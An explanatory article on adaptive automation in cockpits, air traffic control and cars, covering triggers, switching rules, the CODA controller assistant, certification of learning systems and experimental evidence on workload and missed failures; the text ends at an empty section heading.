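# Adaptive automation: how systems that change with use affect predictability and certification

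## What adaptive automation is and the two ways a system can change

Adaptive automation is automation that changes while people are using it. It may do more or less of the work, or alter its own behaviour, in response to its operator, its surroundings or its past operation. Engineers and psychologists have studied the idea since the 1970s, mainly for cockpits and air traffic control, where a person can quickly go from nearly idle to overloaded.

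A current example is CODA, a prototype digital assistant for air traffic controllers. It takes over routine jobs, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code, when traffic and workload build up (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026, *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*). The controller still keeps aircraft safely apart. Unlike a fixed division of work, this arrangement gives controllers help when they need it, but they have to keep track of who is doing what as the division changes during the shift. The designers therefore settled on only three modes. More modes would have matched the help more closely to the workload, but would have given controllers a less stable mental model, meaning their working understanding of what the system does and when it fails.

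Officials who approve safety-critical equipment face a related difficulty because they have to judge a system before anyone relies on it, and an adaptive system is designed to change its behaviour.

### Dividing the work

Function allocation is the division of tasks between human and machine. Designers traditionally settled it once, before the system went into use. They usually relied on the Fitts list, psychologist Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what people do better and what machines do better, and assigned each task to whichever was better at it. In *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, a memorandum from NASA's Langley Research Center, Prinzel (2003) reports the common objection that people and machines are too different for tasks to be divided this simply.

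A second term, level of automation, describes how much of a task the machine does. The best-known scale, by Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes in time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person. Prinzel places adaptive automation at levels 3 to 9. A high level alone does not make a system adaptive. An autopilot that always does the same share of the flying at level 7 is fixed automation, while an aid that moves between levels 4 and 5 as the pilot gets busier is adaptive.

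### What fixed automation does to its operators

The case for varying how work is divided between people and automation starts from the harm a fixed division can do. In the classic account, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary remainder. This usually means monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation undermines people's ability to do either.

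Taking over requires skill, and physical skill fades without practice, especially the judgement of when and how strongly to act. A formerly expert operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may make it oscillate when they take control. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal even though theirs has faded.

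Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Vigilance studies have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they happen.

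Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies, mostly of process plants and cockpits, and its conclusions have needed some qualification. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues describe what became the conventional view, that more automation improves routine performance but worsens the human response when the automation fails, as in the crash of Air France Flight 447. One of them, Christopher Wickens, had found in 2010 with four co-authors that more automation does not always worsen that response. Wickens suggests that clear displays and good training may prevent the problem. Fixed automation therefore has a serious tendency to erode skill and awareness, but this loss is apparently not inevitable.

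Fixed automation can also help at the wrong time. The researcher Earl Wiener called automation clumsy if it reduces workload when there is little to do and adds to it when there is a lot. Prinzel gives the example of a co-pilot who has to reprogram the flight computer during the descent, when they should be looking out for other aircraft.

These complaints suggest dividing work between people and automation according to workload. Bainbridge cited simulator work from 1981 by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young, in which people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. That suggested giving people automated help when workload is high and leaving them in control the rest of the time, which would also keep them in practice.

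### From a queue of tasks to a research programme

William Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois, was already working on such a scheme with a grant from NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976) drew on simulations in which the pilot and computer performed better together if the computer's strategy depended on the current state of the aircraft, the pilot and the computer itself. They contrasted this with a static aid, which follows the same policy in every situation.

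Their model treated the cockpit as a queue in which tasks arrive at random, like customers, and two very different and imperfect servers, the person and the computer, deal with them. The designer has to decide when to switch the computer on. Queueing theory had answers to similar questions. One rule they reviewed starts the server when more than *M* customers are in the system and stops it when *m* or fewer remain. In 1979, as Bainbridge recounts, Yee-Yeen Chu and Rouse tried a computer aid that switched on according to the length of the queue. It took over decisions when one other task was waiting and the person was controlling by hand, or when three were waiting and an autopilot was in control.

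Rouse later gave a reason for letting the aid start the change. The person who most needs help is overloaded, and asking for help is one more task.

By then, theory was well ahead of experiment. According to Hancock and colleagues, the US Navy filled the gap by funding a programme called Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and their university partners also built a system that used brain-wave readings to regulate a person's engagement with a tracking task. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) applied the approach to air traffic control in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, using a secondary task to gauge the controller's spare capacity.

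Prinzel's memorandum on the direction of the Langley research also records opposition to adaptive automation. Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that adaptive automation, as it then stood, was "a potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need to be responsible for a flight's safety. Billings, himself a NASA researcher, wanted automation to be predictable to the people working with it.

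The dispute over authority is why adaptive automation is distinguished from adaptable automation. In adaptive automation, the system changes the division of work when it detects a measured condition, called the trigger. In adaptable automation, the division changes only when the human operator orders it. For example, an adaptive car switches on its lane-keeping when the driver seems drowsy, while an adaptable one waits for the driver to press a button. Veyrié and colleagues call designs hybrid when either the system or the operator may start the change within agreed limits. Older writing uses the terms more loosely, and Prinzel describes adaptive automation as automation in which the system and pilot share control over the changes.

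### Preset rules and learning in service

Whether a person or the system starts a change is a separate question from where the new behaviour comes from. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), illustrate this with a program that looks up its settings in a table according to airspeed and outside temperature. As the aircraft speeds up, the program reads new values and behaves differently, but engineers worked out every value before the flight. Many flight controls use this method, called gain scheduling. A gain is how strongly a controller reacts to a given error.

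Wilkinson and colleagues contrast this with an active feedback process, in which the software measures the system's performance against a goal, makes a small change to its own parameters, and repeats. Because the parameter values are set during operation, based on measured performance, the system can cope with conditions its designers didn't foresee. In one common form, model reference adaptive control, engineers supply a model of how the aircraft should respond to a command. The software compares the real response with the modelled one and adjusts the controller to reduce the difference.

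The table is a case of rule-based adaptation: the system moves among behaviours that people fixed, and could examine, before use. The feedback process is a case of learning in service: the system changes its own parameters, after approval, from data that it meets in operation. A few symbols make the difference exact. Let *x* stand for the conditions measured now and *y* for the system's output. With a table *T*, the output is

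*y* = *f*(*x*, *T*(*x*)),

and anyone who has the table and the current conditions can work it out. With learning in service, the output is

*y* = *f*(*x*, *θ*), where after each step *θ* becomes *g*(*θ*, *x*, *e*).

Here *θ* is the set of parameters and *e* is the difference between the desired and actual results. The value of *θ* at any moment is the learned state, which reflects everything the system has encountered so far. Some rule-based systems also remember things, such as their current mode, but the modes are few and engineers can list them.

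Wilkinson and colleagues use "adaptive" only for active feedback, so they class the table as non-adaptive. By their definition, the preset thresholds that move CODA between its modes would not count as adaptation. Researchers who study operators use the word more broadly, for any system that shifts the division of work by itself, which can include systems of either kind.

Learning also does not have to continue after approval. The companies Goodrich and Barron Associates trained a neural network to work out the fuel level in an aircraft's tanks from sensor signals. A neural network is a program that fits a large set of adjustable weights to examples. The shape of the tanks and the quirks of the sensors ruled out a simple formula, and the conventional solution was a very large table. Once the network was accurate enough, the engineers switched off the training and fixed the weights. The result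 is a frozen model, which always gives the same reading for the same signals in the air. Wilkinson and colleagues think using it in operation raises much the same concerns as using conventional software, provided that engineers have checked how the network behaves between the points on which they trained and tested it.

### Deterministic and still hard to predict

A system that learns in service can be fully deterministic, even though people often expect a system with no randomness to be predictable. Wilkinson and colleagues define a deterministic system as one in which no randomness enters into its future states, so the same starting state and the same sequence of events always lead to the same result.

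For example, two aircraft of the same design might have controllers that multiply each command by a gain that starts at 1.0. After every manoeuvre, the software increases the gain by one tenth of any shortfall in the response. The first aircraft responds as intended, so its gain stays at 1.0. The second has a worn part and falls short by 0.2 on each of five manoeuvres, which raises its gain to 1.1. If both pilots now give a command of 10, the first controller outputs 10 and the second outputs 11. The process is deterministic, but nobody could have predicted the output of 11 from the design and the current command alone. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, one can predict the performance of such a system only by knowing its learning history.

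A system can also be predictable without being strictly deterministic. Every physical system contains some randomness, such as electrical noise in its sensors, but engineers still call it predictable if the noise doesn't appreciably change what the system does. Wilkinson and colleagues found the words "deterministic" and "nondeterministic" so confusing that they dropped them for the rest of their report and instead asked how well people could understand, predict and verify the effects of adaptation.

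Rule-based systems can be hard to predict simply because their rules have many possible combinations of inputs. If a rule takes in four measurements and each can be low, medium or high, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A controller with a dozen aircraft on the screen can't go through all of them, although an engineer at a desk can.

### What operators and certifiers each need to know

Predictability is how well a person can say beforehand what the system will do in a given situation. It depends on who is predicting, because an operator and a certifier ask about different situations.

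An operator needs to know which tasks are theirs at the moment, what the machine will do in the next few seconds or minutes, and whether the division of work will change while they are busy. Bainbridge cites Kenneth Enstrom and Rouse's 1977 argument that the person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the pair will have the same trouble as a human team with no clear division of responsibility. For this, the operator needs a mental model good enough to act on, which they can keep correcting with experience, but doesn't need to know the equations.

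Before people use a system, a certifier has to answer for the whole range of conditions in which they will use it. Verification means showing by test, analysis or proof that a system meets its stated requirements. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that the system meets the safety rules for its use. For example, one US rule for large aircraft requires that certain short oscillations die away quickly, typically within a single swing, across the range of operating speeds. The manufacturer verifies this with calculations and flight tests, and the authority accepts the evidence as part of certifying the aircraft. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that this kind of safety assurance assumes people can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation begins.

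A system can be predictable to its operator but hard to certify, or the reverse. Model reference control adjusts its parameters to keep the aircraft responding in the same way. When it works, the pilot can predict the aircraft very well and may not notice any change, but the certifier has to deal with parameter values that nobody could list in advance. When an assistant takes over tasks by preset rules, the certifier can inspect every rule before the system enters service, but a busy controller may still not know which tasks the assistant has taken over.

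## How a system decides when and what to change

An adaptive system repeats one loop while it runs. It senses something about the operator, the task or the surroundings, estimates how much help the operator needs, compares the estimate with a rule, makes any change the rule requires, and tells the operator. Suppose an assistant for air traffic controllers has a rule to take over routine messages whenever a controller has 12 or more aircraft. It counts 14, classes the controller as busy, takes over the messages, marks them on the screen as its own, and counts again a few seconds later.

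Any of these steps can go wrong. The count may leave out an aircraft that is about to enter the sector. Fourteen aircraft on parallel routes may be less work than six on converging ones, so the workload estimate can be wrong even when the count is right. Twelve may be a poor limit for this controller, and the messages may not be what is taking up their time. The controller may also not notice the mark on the screen. Finally, the system's help changes the workload it measures next.

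### What the system can change

Most early research dealt with only one kind of change, in function allocation. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, set out a broader framework with four kinds:

- **Function allocation**, or who does a task. One naval system classifies the routine contacts itself and leaves the difficult ones to the operator.
- **Task scheduling**, or when people do their tasks and in what order. Airliners hold back minor warnings during takeoff and landing so as not to interrupt the pilots.
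- **Interaction**, or how information passes between person and machine. An experimental message system for soldiers normally delivers messages as they arrive, but when a soldier is overloaded it holds them until the soldier asks.
- **Content**, or what information the system presents. A car's map can show every street in a town and only the main roads on a motorway.

One system may make several of these changes together. The soldiers' message system also sorts the messages, which changes the function allocation, and reorders them.

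Each kind of change has its own drawback. When a machine takes over part of a task, the person must now monitor and coordinate with it, and may remain responsible for the result without having the authority to decide how the machine produces it. Changes to content can remove a fact that the operator later needs. Designers have mostly avoided changing the style of interaction, such as whether the machine waits for approval or acts unless stopped, because operators build their mental models on consistent behaviour.

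### What sets off a change

Feigh and colleagues also sort triggers into five types, according to where the information comes from: the operator, the system itself, the environment, the task or mission, and time or place. A car that makes its steering more sensitive at high speed uses a system trigger, and an aircraft that starts its defences on detecting anti-aircraft radar uses an environmental one. Their operator triggers include a direct request for help, which makes the automation adaptable rather than adaptive. They note that researchers have concentrated on when to start an adaptation and have studied much less how long it should last and when to end it. The ending matters too, because autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly have caused accidents.

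The hard part is telling whether a person needs help. Designers have tried several kinds of evidence.

External events are the simplest triggers. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski define critical events mostly by distance, such as a hostile missile coming within a set range before the crew has engaged it. The trigger responds as fast as the sensors do, and designers can set the range to leave time for action. But an event is evidence about the situation, not the person, so the machine may step in when an officer is already handling the missile and do nothing for an officer who is struggling with a hundred ordinary contacts. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore use events only as a safety net for single contacts that someone has missed, and look for other signs of general overload.

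Task load is one such sign. Their system counts the contacts on the display and gives extra weight to those that are unknown, suspect or hostile, because these take more thought. In a test, 18 university students worked through scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 contacts, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload from 1 to 5 every 100 seconds, and the average rating rose significantly from each scenario to the next. The total number of contacts and the number of hostile ones rose together, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

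A count like this is available immediately, and schedules or flight plans can extend it into the near future. But it measures the demands on a person, not their capacity, which training raises and fatigue lowers. Demand can also fall before the person has recovered. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), a paper on people supervising groups of robots, describes earlier findings that the effects of a busy period persist after workload drops. A system that withdraws help as soon as the count falls may therefore do so too early.

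Operator performance is closer to what designers care about. Montgomery had people control a process in a fictional system while monitoring two secondary tasks. The machine could take over one of these tasks when their performance fell below an acceptable level. Other laboratory studies, such as Kaber and colleagues' work on air traffic control, add an artificial task only to measure the operator's spare capacity. De Greef and Arciszewski consider this unworkable on a real ship.

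They instead measure the operator's performance on the main task. Their machine makes its own assessment of every contact, even when a person is handling it. If the machine's and the operator's assessments differ more often, or the operator takes longer to respond to alerts about the differences, the system treats this as a sign of overload. Neither measure is good enough alone, because few significant events occur in any one minute and reaction times vary widely.

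A performance trigger also acts late, because it activates only after performance has declined. Once the machine has taken over a task, the system can no longer measure human performance on it, so it needs another basis for deciding when to hand the task back. Johnson reports that performance-triggered adaptation has sometimes increased people's perceived workload and fatigue.

Physiological signals could measure workload continuously without interrupting the work. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) tested this with 12 student air traffic controllers, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic so that the software could learn which features of their brain waves distinguished the two. During the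 test, the software analysed overlapping two-second stretches of signal, averaged the results over the last 30 seconds, and compared the average with a threshold set for that student. When the average exceeded the threshold, the display showed only critical alarms, hid irrelevant aircraft, and made the calling aircraft and collision alerts easier to spot. The students kept all their tasks, and in the framework of Feigh and colleagues these are changes to content and interaction.

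The adaptation came on significantly more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic. But in the calibration data, the software distinguished the two with an average accuracy of only 75%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Averaging the workload index over 30 seconds also causes a delay. Suppose a student's index jumps from 0.30 to 0.60 and stays there, and the threshold is 0.48, the average in the study. The 30-second average rises by 0.01 per second, so it takes 18 seconds to reach the threshold. A shorter averaging period would make the system respond faster but switch more often because of noise.

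Physiological measures also have deeper problems. De Greef and Arciszewski point out that the body's reaction lags behind the workload, and that a strong reaction may only mean that someone is working harder and coping well. Veyrié and colleagues add that many things besides workload affect signals such as heart rate, and that studies disagree about how some mental states affect them.

How well a trigger works can also depend on the change that follows it. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared triggers based on performance and on heart rate, each with complete or partial reallocation of the work. Heart rate with partial reallocation led to nearly 114% more errors than the other combinations. Those did not differ significantly from one another, so heart rate was no worse than performance as a trigger when the machine took over completely.

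Predictive models are meant to let a system adapt before a problem starts. Some use a theory of attention to estimate a person's workload from moment to moment, and others infer what the person intends to do next from a pattern of actions. A good prediction can make up for the delay in other measures. But prediction also adds a source of error, because the system may respond to a workload peak that never arrives or miss one that its model did not include.

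Every kind of evidence has gaps, so many designers combine several kinds. Park, McCurry and Trafton tested a trigger that required both a critical event and eye movements suggesting that the operator's attention was elsewhere. People made fewer errors with it than with an inaccurate trigger, which at least shows that the timing of help matters.

### Keeping the system from switching back and forth

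Even an accurate measurement can produce bad behaviour if the rule for switching automation on and off is too simple. Suppose a system scores workload from 0 to 100 and automates a task whenever the score is above 70. If the readings are 68, 72, 69, 73 and 68, automation comes on at 72, goes off at 69, comes on again at 73 and goes off at 68. It switches four times although the workload has hardly changed.

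The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using one threshold to engage the automation and a lower one to release it. If the automation engages at 75 and releases at 60, the same five readings cause no switches. However, the automation also engages later when workload really is climbing. If the readings go 68, 72, 76, it engages at the second reading with the single threshold but only at the third with the pair. With the pair, it never engages if workload climbs to 74 and stays there.

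| Reading | One threshold at 70 | Engage at 75, release at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | off | off |
| 72 | on | off |
| 69 | off | off |
| 73 | on | off |
| 68 | off | off |

Another remedy is a dwell time, the length of time a score must stay past the threshold before the system switches. If the system had one threshold at 70 and required two readings in a row above it, these readings would again cause no switches. However, the system would also have to wait for a second reading before responding to a real rise.

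Automation can also cause oscillation by reducing the workload that triggered it. Suppose an operator's workload scores 76 without automation, and automation lowers the score by 10 points. With a single threshold at 70, automation turns on, the score falls to 66, automation turns off, the score returns to 76, and the cycle repeats. If automation instead turns on above 75 and off below 60, it stays on at 66. But if it lowered the score by 20 points, the score would fall to 56 and the cycle would start again. The gap between the thresholds therefore has to be wide enough to allow for this reduction, which designers may not know in advance and which may differ between operators.

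It is still unclear whether such a loop stabilises with a real person in it. In a second experiment, Lagu tracked the level of automation over time and found no strong evidence that it stabilised within 30 minutes.

Unnecessary switches matter because each one has a cost. *What to Automate* (2013) warns that a change in the level of automation may temporarily reduce the operator's performance. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) builds such costs into the rule itself. Let *h* be the cost of switching control to the human, *a* the cost of switching it to the machine, and *p* the human's propensity to override the machine. In the simplest case, a human override is worth its cost only if

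*p* ≥ *h* / (*h* + *a*).

The threshold is 0.5 if both switches carry the same penalty, and it rises to 0.75 if switching to the human carries three times the penalty. To use the formula, someone has to put a number on the mental effort of taking over.

### CODA's rules for air traffic control

CODA, the prototype assistant for air traffic controllers, shows what a full set of rules looks like. Veyrié and colleagues use three classes of trigger. Traffic covers the number of aircraft and the complexity of their routes. Task load covers the routine jobs that are pending and the controller's recent actions at the workstation. Mental state comes from sensors that estimate things like stress, fatigue and drowsiness, with a higher score meaning a greater need for support. The system rates each class as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and for the near future, and combines the two ratings:

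score = *w*₁ × current rating + *w*₂ × predicted rating, where *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1.

It then takes the highest of the three scores. For example, suppose both weights are 0.5. Traffic is medium now and forecast to be high soon, so it scores 2.5. Task load stays medium and scores 2, while mental state stays low and scores 1. The overall score is 2.5, so a traffic forecast can trigger help before the controller is busy.

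The score moves CODA between three modes:

| Mode | What CODA does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Allocates all tasks |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a task | Must approve first |
| Proactive-Strong | Starts taking over a task and gives notice | Can veto or reclaim it |

Each step up has its own threshold and dwell time. The thresholds for stepping down are lower, and the dwell times are at least as long. CODA may enter Proactive-Strong only if its estimate of the controller's mental state is reliable enough. Veyrié and colleagues leave the values of the thresholds and dwell times for later work.

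In the explanation of the rules, CODA may stay in Proactive-Light or go to Manual when the mental-state estimate fails, depending on the safety policy, but the list of rules always sends it from Proactive-Light to Manual. Under that list, a busy controller would lose CODA's recommendations because of a sensor fault, then get them back after the dwell time, since traffic alone is enough to re-enter Proactive-Light. The formula also allows one high score to trigger a step up, so a drowsy controller with almost no traffic would get more automation and even less to do. Elsewhere in the paper, a high mental-state score supports a step up only if traffic or task load is also high.

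Six quantities with three ratings each give 3⁶ = 729 possible situations. To make the policy easier to inspect, the designers also expressed it as a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in "increase", "decrease" or "no change". They limited each path to four questions, so the tree can have at most 16 endings. To check and tune the rules, they collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers about what CODA should do in particular situations.

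CODA may never take over anything that keeps aircraft apart. This rules out detecting and resolving conflicts, handling emergencies, giving holding clearances, and changing an aircraft's heading, height or speed for separation. If CODA detects a conflict or a possible one, the flights involved stay entirely with the controller. The limit also depends on a task's purpose, so CODA may help with a speed change to smooth traffic flow, but not with the same change to keep two aircraft apart. This boundary is sensible but hard to program, because a controller may be delaying an instruction to keep their options open, and CODA has no access to that plan. The controller then has to reject the suggestion or take the task back.

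The designers developed the rules and the display in three workshops in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024. The participants included eight air traffic control instructors, each with more than 15 years of experience. They valued help with routine tasks but had firm conditions:

- **More time to object.** The prototype gave controllers five seconds to veto a takeover. They called this "much too short" and said that 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA had started on it.
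- **Advance notice.** They wanted the timeline to show mode changes about five or six minutes ahead, because a change affects how they plan.
- **Visible actions.** They asked for links to the radar screen, with a symbol beside anything CODA had changed, and for clear labels on tasks.
- **Little information about their own mental state.** A simple fatigue warning would do, with details available on request.
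- **Moderate use.** They worried about losing their skills if CODA did too much of the routine work.

The designers responded by making the veto period longer or adjustable and by letting the controller reclaim a task until CODA begins to carry it out. After that, the controller has to correct any problem through normal procedures. A longer veto period also delays help in Proactive-Strong, which is meant for moments when the controller is very busy. A controller too busy to read the notice will still let the takeover go ahead without having agreed to it.

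The display informs controllers by moving each flight's card between a controller column and a CODA column. A short message explains what changed, why, what will happen next and what the controller can do about it. Controllers did not want fuller explanations, which would have given them one more thing to monitor.

The paper describes a design and has no data on whether CODA reduces workload, prevents errors or keeps controllers better informed. The project published its trials with controllers separately. The workshops are good evidence of what some experienced controllers would accept. But the specific figures for veto times and advance notice came from the last workshop, which only two controllers attended, so other designers should treat them as starting points.

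### Different rules for driving

A car's level of automation already changes during a trip as the driver switches features such as adaptive cruise control on and off. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, argue that this changing level matters more for everyday safety than the fixed level in the car's specifications. They suggest that the car could adjust the level to suit the driver and the road.

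In a companion proposal, Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, base the rule on whether the driver and the car can manage the driving between them. Both get a deficit from 0, meaning fully able to drive, to 1, meaning unable to contribute. For a given road, the cumulative deficit is

CD = driver deficit + vehicle deficit − 1.

For example, if a drowsy driver has a deficit of 0.7 and the car has a deficit of 0.5, the result is 0.2. A positive result means that the driver and car together can't safely do the whole task, and the car should make a safety stop before the result becomes positive. If the car's deficit were 0.2, the result would be −0.1, which leaves a small margin.

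CODA does more when traffic gets heavier, whereas under the proposal the driver may have to do more when the road gets more complex. The difference makes sense because CODA relieves controllers of side tasks so that they can concentrate on the main one, while a car's automation takes over the driving itself, and a driver with less to do may stop paying attention. The proposal is still a framework because nobody has a reliable way to calculate the deficits or the complexity of the road.

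In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems), Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) measure danger instead of estimating workload. Their controller uses time headway, the gap to the car in front divided by one's own speed, and time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. With a gap of 30 metres, a car travelling at 20 metres per second has a headway of 1.5 seconds. If it is closing at 5 metres per second, its time to collision is 6 seconds.

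The controller predicts these values one or two steps ahead, using the acceleration the driver has just chosen. In Nominal mode, it leaves the driver's choice alone. If it predicts that either value will fall below a warning limit, it switches to Advisory mode and prompts the driver to look again. If it predicts a fall below a second, lower limit, it switches to Intervention mode and brakes. A separate "safe" limit governs the return to normal and serves the same purpose as the lower release threshold in the workload example.

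This trigger uses quantities that a car can measure and acts only when there is a specific danger, so an exhausted driver who is keeping a good distance gets no help. Hajnorouzi and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated driver, with no human participants. They reduced that driver to a model with 13 states, and software found a strategy that keeps the car behind the one in front whatever the model does. This guarantee applies to real drivers only to the extent that they behave like the model.

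## What experiments show about workload, awareness and missed failures

Researchers, working mostly with students in simulators, have tested whether adaptive automation reduces workload and keeps people alert enough to notice when it fails. There is fairly good evidence that it makes work feel easier, but weaker evidence that it keeps people aware of what is going on. It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from changing the automation at the right moment rather than from changing it now and then on any schedule.

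### Average effects across 35 studies

Johnson's (2025) meta-analysis in *Teaming With Technology* averaged the results of 35 studies published between January 2000 and August 2025. Each study compared people whose automation changed during the task with people who had fixed automation or none.

Johnson gives the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a slight correction for small samples. For example, if workload ratings out of 100 have a standard deviation of 16, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 8 points. Positive values favour adaptive automation.

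| Outcome | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | wider than the others |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with adaptive automation reports less workload than about 69% of the comparison group and performs better than about 64%. Johnson calls the workload effect large, but its size, 0.5, is medium by the usual rule of thumb. Of the three effects with stated intervals, the safety effect is the least certain because the lower end of its interval is close to zero.

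Johnson could not calculate an average for learning because only two of the studies tested people on the manual task afterwards. One found no difference between people who had used adaptive and static automation, and the other found that people performed the task slightly worse after adaptive automation. No study measured whether people kept their skills over the long term, although loss of skill was one of Bainbridge's main complaints about fixed automation.

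The biggest weakness of these averages is that each side of Johnson's comparison mixes different conditions. The adaptive side includes systems that change by themselves and systems that change when the operator orders it. The other side includes both fixed automation and fully manual work. If a study compares adaptive automation with manual work, workload may be lower only because a machine does some of the work, which would support using automation but not making it adaptive.

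The safety figure also averages several measures, including situation awareness, detection of critical events and recovery after a failure. A system could improve one and worsen another without the average showing it.

Johnson also does not state how many of the 35 studies measured each outcome. Only about half of the studies found better performance on the main task. Johnson planned to report how much the results varied between studies and to check for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, but the published results include no figures for either. The three stated intervals are all exactly 0.50 wide, which is surprising if they are based on different numbers of studies. The reference list has only 22 entries, some of them theory or reviews, so other researchers can't identify all 35 studies and redo the calculation.

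The averages therefore indicate the direction of the effects reasonably well but their size poorly. The same applies to Johnson's finding that triggers based on the operator's state gave the strongest gains and those based on performance the weakest. The paper gives no separate figures for this finding.

### What the other reviews found

Three other recent reviews are more cautious, partly because they found few experiments. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023) narrowed 14,001 search results on automation design to 14 articles that reported data on adaptive automation for *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*. Six were about cars, five about aerospace, one about ships and two about no particular industry.

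Saghafian and colleagues did not calculate averages, and the results they summarize are mixed. Workload was generally lower with adaptive automation than with manual work or fixed automation. Overall performance tended to be better, but in a few studies the difference was not statistically significant. A 2017 experiment by Chen and co-authors found no arrangement that gave the best performance and also preserved people's awareness of the situation. Saghafian and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say whether adaptive automation is effective across all contexts. They think it works best on faults that its designers planned for, while people cope better with unexpected ones. Johnson's analysis includes some of the same experiments, so agreement between the two reviews is not wholly independent evidence.

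For the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory's *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) collected 2,555 records from the previous decade and narrowed them to 133 relevant articles. Most were literature reviews, design specifications or philosophical papers that mentioned adaptive automation without trying it out, and only 13 applied it.

Even a count of 13 articles is generous, because one evaluated a holographic checklist for pilots flying alone and another tested software that recognises when a pilot has become spatially disoriented. Vogl and colleagues found the 13 too different to compare directly, so they drew up ten design recommendations, such as keeping manual intervention available and giving pilots practice with failures. The recommendations are sensible, but they are based on judgement, and the review can't show how much difference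 any of them makes.

The largest of the three, *Adaptive Automation* (Bernabei and Costantino, 2024), covers 181 documents. It deals mainly with definitions, history and design, with an emphasis on manufacturing. Bernabei and Costantino found few practical applications in factories. They also warn that the experiments are hard to reproduce in industry, partly because some experimenters limited how long a task could stay automated.

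All these reviews cover a literature with many more proposals than tests. Averaging results also can't explain why adaptive automation helps when it does, so the individual experiments matter more.

### Missed failures and ten minutes of manual control

People who supervise reliable automation tend to stop checking it. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues measured this with simulated cockpit tasks in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Students watched four gauges while steering a circle onto a target and keeping two fuel tanks at the right level. When a gauge drifted too far, the automation normally lit a red warning and corrected the gauge. Sometimes it did neither, and the student then had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

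In one experiment, the automation failed on 35% of the large drifts for some students and on only 10% for others. Among the 36 students in the analysis, those with the less reliable automation caught 90.9% of its failures, while those with the more reliable automation caught 79.6%. A companion experiment showed the same pattern, but the result was not statistically significant. According to Vogl and colleagues, Marquez and Ramirez similarly found in 2014 that people in a simulated lunar landing detected failures more accurately when failures were more frequent, whatever the level of automation.

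This is a problem for designers, who don't want to make automation less reliable just to keep people alert. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried giving the task back to the person for a while.

Their participants flew a simulator for three sessions of 30 minutes. They steered and managed fuel by hand while the automation looked after the engine gauges, and they had to notice when it failed. The researchers compared three arrangements:

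- In the "model-based" group, everyone took over the engine gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and then the automation took them back.
- In the "performance-based" group, only people who had missed too many failures up to that point took over the gauges.
- In the control groups, the automation kept the gauges throughout.

For the first 40 minutes with automation, all the groups were bad at detecting failures. When the automation resumed after ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before. The manual work probably helped by making people look at the gauges again and remember how the engine normally behaves, but the experiment did not test this directly. Since the control groups had no interruption, some of the benefit may have come from the break in routine rather than the manual work.

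In the model-based group, the change came at the same time for everyone, regardless of how busy or inattentive they were. This worked, as did the version that responded to each person's performance. A timetable could therefore provide this particular benefit without sensors or an estimate of workload. It is also much easier to predict, because a pilot can know before takeoff when they will take over the gauges.

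### Whether the timing matters

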